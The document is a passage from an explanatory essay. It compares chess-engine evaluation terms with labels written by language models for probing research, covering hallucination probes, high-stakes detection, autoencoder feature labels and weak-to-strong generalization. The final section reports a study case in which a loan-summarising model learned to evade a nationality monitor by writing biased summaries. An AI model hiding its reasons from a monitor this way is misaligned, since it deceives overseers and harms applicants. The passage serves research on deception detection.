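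The results suggest different explanations for different terms. NNUE clearly uses material, but the value of a piece changes with the phase of the game, so a single weight describes it imperfectly. Space is the term NNUE is most likely to lack, since it explains almost none of the evaluation and is hardly easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input. For king safety, the low probe score and the disputed positions suggest that NNUE computes a different measure of danger. If so, no weighting of Stockfish's terms would reproduce it.

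## Labels made by classifiers in language-model research

Researchers who probe language models for concepts such as danger or truthfulness often have another model label the text, because nobody has written a formula that calculates them from a conversation. The rest of the procedure is the same as in chess.

Researchers used automatic labels for probing before today's chatbots existed. *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) probed translation networks for parts of speech, using both gold-standard and automatic tags for Arabic and German but only automatic tags for French and Czech. On an Arabic–English network that read whole words, the probes were right 89.6% of the time on automatic tags and 80.3% on gold-standard ones. A tagger's mistakes may be more regular than human choices and so easier for a probe to learn, but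 the automatically tagged Arabic training set was also about five times as large and came from the talks the network had learned to translate. For a German network that read letter by letter, accuracy was 94.6% on both kinds of tag.

Parsers and sentiment classifiers can supply labels in the same way, and language models now label text for many such tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a GPT model produced 25,000 labels for $29. On three of the four networks tested, classifiers trained on those labels beat classifiers trained on human labels that cost $316. A language model's errors can favor one class, though. The model in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) matched 86.4% of human labels, but it flagged 748 harmless texts as hateful and missed only 270 hateful ones.

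### Invented names and dates

Language models sometimes invent details such as a birth date or a citation, an error known as hallucination. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect these details as the model writes them. They had several open models write long factual answers, then gave the answers to Claude Sonnet 4, which could search the web. They prompted Claude to pick out names, places, dates, quantities and citations, look for evidence, and mark each detail "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted details with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

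A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. With so few labels, the true agreement rate could be from about 71% to 92%. For a larger test, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. It did not pick out the other 175 errors, and it never marked a planted error as supported. In long answers, the researchers score their probes only on details that Claude picked out, so an error that Claude misses does not affect the probe's score.

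A linear probe for hallucinated details reached an AUC of 0.87 on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for the best baseline that measures the model's uncertainty. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported details, the probe found 65% of the hallucinated ones. A version that also retrained small parts of the network reached an AUC of 0.90, but it is not strictly a probe.

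Some of the probe's success could come from predicting Claude's mistakes. Suppose a quarter of the details are invented, and Claude flags all of those plus 15.8% of the true ones. About a third of the flagged details are then true. If the false flags were random, even a perfect detector of invented details would have an AUC of only 0.84, so a higher score would mean that the probe predicts some of the false flags. This could happen with obscure facts, because Claude's prompt includes an instruction to be sceptical of obscure claims, and the probed model is probably less sure of them too, even when they are true. But if 40% or more of the details are invented, a probe could score 0.90 without predicting any of the false flags.

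The labels also mark some errors imprecisely. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may be false even though the academy is real, and in such cases Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase. The probes are not yet reliable enough to control a model's answers. When the researchers made the model decline to answer whenever the probe flagged a hallucination, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

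### Conversations with high stakes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They used GPT-4o to write roughly 8,000 training texts and to score them. Their scoring prompt did not define "high-stakes". Instead, they told GPT-4o to use its prior knowledge and give each text a stakes score and a confidence score, both from 1 to 10. They dropped texts with low confidence or a stakes score of 4 to 7, and labelled the rest low-stakes (1 to 3) or high-stakes (8 to 10).

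GPT-4o then labeled six existing data sets, including medical notes and posts about mental health. The main probe, which learns how much weight to give each word or part of a word, had an average AUC of about 0.92 on these and over 0.99 on new synthetic texts. A classifier that only counted words labeled 88.9% of the training texts correctly, so many of their labels can be predicted from vocabulary alone. On the six existing data sets, however, the probe did far better than a word-based classifier.

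The researchers labelled samples from each data set themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other only 77.6% of the time. If everyone's mistakes were independent, these figures would imply that each person was right about 87% of the time and GPT-4o about 99%. But "right" here only means matching what these annotators would say on average, and the samples excluded conversations that GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous. Excluding those also makes the probe's task easier, as leaving out the middle 90% of positions did for the Leela classifiers.

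Some of the probe's failures look like reactions to single words. It classified a question about leaving with a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered its score for dangerous requests. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply replicate GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes".

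### Labels for features that nobody chose

Language models also write labels for the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researcher starts with a feature and needs a description of it, whereas probing starts with a concept and looks for it in the activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a judge model reads texts that activate the feature, writes a description, and uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

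In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated this procedure for 30 features. GPT-5 mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. The match rate may overstate their agreement, because if most texts don't activate a feature, two judges who usually answer "no" will agree on most of them.

A description can also predict a feature well without distinguishing it from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Many of Stockfish's 93 labels also overlap, but its source code shows exactly how they do.

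### Compared with engine labels

| | Stockfish term | Label from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | About a tenth of a cent per text in the TikTok study |
| Definition | Published source code | A prompt and billions of parameters |
| Same input twice | The same score | Possibly a different label |
| Reason for a label | Anyone can recalculate it | The model can give a reason, which may not be the real one |
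| After an edit to the input | The exact new score | A new label that may contain a new error |
| Training shared with the probed network | None for AlphaZero | Probably much of the same public text |
| Information the label needs | All in the position | Often partly outside the text |

Chess-engine labels and language-model labels both reflect the biases of the system that made them, but a language model's biases are harder to find. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to a prompt changed the labels. The TikTok study used two labelling models, and the classifiers trained on their labels had similar overall scores but made different mistakes. One labelling model over-flagged topics that involve a lot of metaphor. Two versions of Stockfish also produce different labels, but a researcher can compare their code to find out why.

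Even simple automatic graders can introduce artifacts into the labels. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the grader marked some correct answers as wrong, along with every answer it could not parse. In one evaluation, a rule based only on length beat the probes in all 20 runs. The labels may partly explain this result if the unparseable answers were unusually long.

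As with Stockfish, consistent labels are not necessarily correct. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) had GPT-5 mini label answers as factual or hallucinated, then recheck those it had labeled hallucinated, and they discarded any whose second verdict differed. On one set of short questions with reference answers, this removed up to 25% of the answers, because the first check used the references and the second used only the model's own knowledge. On long answers without references, it removed at most 7%. Fujikawa and Sato explain that both checks then relied on the same knowledge, so their verdicts differed less often.

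A labelling model can also make the same mistakes as the model under study. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate or closely related. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If GPT-4o and Llama share a misconception, GPT-4o will label a false statement as true, and a probe on Llama can score well by detecting that misconception.

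### When the labeller and human annotators disagree

As with king-safety labels in chess, the most useful texts for testing a probe are those where the labelling model and human annotators disagree. In an invented example, the model and a panel of annotators agree on 87% of 1,000 conversations. The probe was trained on the model's labels for other conversations.

| Model's label | Panel's label | Conversations | Probe predicts "high-stakes" |
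|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 430 | 400 (93%) |
| High | Low | 90 | 63 (70%) |
| Low | High | 40 | 14 (35%) |
| Low | Low | 440 | 35 (8%) |

The probe agrees with the model on 89% of all conversations and with the panel on 85%. The two middle rows give a better indication of which one it follows. A probe that followed the panel would flag about 8% of the conversations in the second row and 93% in the third, while one that followed the model would flag many in the second and few in the third. This probe is closer to the model in both rows. Checking both matters because a probe that flags too much would match the model in the second row and the panel in the third.

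This result has several possible explanations. The probe may have learned patterns specific to the labelling model, or the probed network may represent the concept in the same way as that model. Training a second probe on the panel's labels would help to distinguish these. If its outputs match the panel's labels on new disputed conversations, the activations contain the information that the panel's labels reflect, and the first probe's behaviour came from its training labels. The labelling model may also be right, but establishing that requires a third source. In chess, later moves can provide one. When AlphaZero's probe disagreed with Stockfish about positions in the middle of a queen exchange, the next capture showed which was more accurate.

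The human checks in the studies of hallucinated details and high-stakes conversations are too small for this test. Obeso and colleagues' 50 labels include only 8 disagreements, and McKenzie and colleagues' samples probably include a few dozen at most. In a related check, Obeso and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 answers. Their Llama 3.3 70B probe, trained on Sonnet 4's labels, had an AUC of 0.933 against Sonnet's labels and 0.941 against Opus's. A probe that had mainly learned Sonnet's peculiarities should have done worse against Opus's labels. But the two Claude models probably share many peculiarities, and the AUCs cover all the labels, not only the disputed ones.

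The closest published test, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), concerns whole models instead of probes. Researchers trained large language models (the students) on labels from smaller ones (the supervisors) and compared both with the true answers. In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be copying mistakes on at least 10% of the examples. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

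The researchers also trained linear probes, which averaged 72% accuracy when trained on the true answers and did worse when trained on the smaller models' labels. Accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers trained the large model itself on the flawed labels before fitting a probe to the true answers, so training a model on flawed labels can make the true concept easier for a probe to read.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that a model can retain correct information even when it gives wrong answers. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. Probes trained only on texts without "Bob" could still read the correct answer from the middle layers when the name was present. The errors were in the model's output, so this is not quite the same test as training a probe on wrong labels.

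Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why some labelling errors are copied and others aren't. For a linear probe fitted by least squares with unlimited data, the average squared error against the truth is

A + ‖Pe‖².

Here A is the error the probe would have with perfect labels, e is the labeller's error, and Pe is the part of e that a weighted sum of the activations can reproduce. As with engine errors, the probe reproduces the labeller's mistakes that the activations encode, such as giving too much weight to the word "emergency", but not the others.

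Two equally accurate labellers can therefore produce very different probes. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the labellers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. They also prove that a researcher cannot always tell which case applies from unlabelled text, even with an unlimited amount of it. The researcher needs some trusted labels, which the disagreement test gets from people.

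### What the text leaves out

Stockfish can calculate a label from the chess position alone, but checking a sentence about someone's birth date requires outside knowledge. A successful probe on a language model can therefore be more informative than one on a chess network, because the model may be supplying knowledge it learned in training. In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, detectors built on larger models did better even on text written by other models, as expected if the detectors draw on stored knowledge. However, larger models also gave the detectors more parameters to train, and the wording of a sentence can hint at whether it is true.

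Some labels depend on where a model is used. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a model that supplies stock prices to a trading company, where a routine answer can have serious consequences. Their probe often missed such cases. Describing the setting to both the labeller and the probed model can reduce this problem.

Intentions are harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. In one of their cases, a model was trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants from disfavoured groups more critically.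 The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of criticizing some applicants, and the summaries look the same in either case.

More annotators or a stronger labelling model would not settle such a case if they read the same transcript. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation to see how the model responds. For example, a researcher could tell the loan model that nobody is monitoring its summaries. If it then began to mention nationality, that would be some evidence that it had been hiding its reasons. A chess researcher does not need such an experiment to label a position, because Stockfish's king-safety term depends only on where the pieces stand, not on what either player intends.
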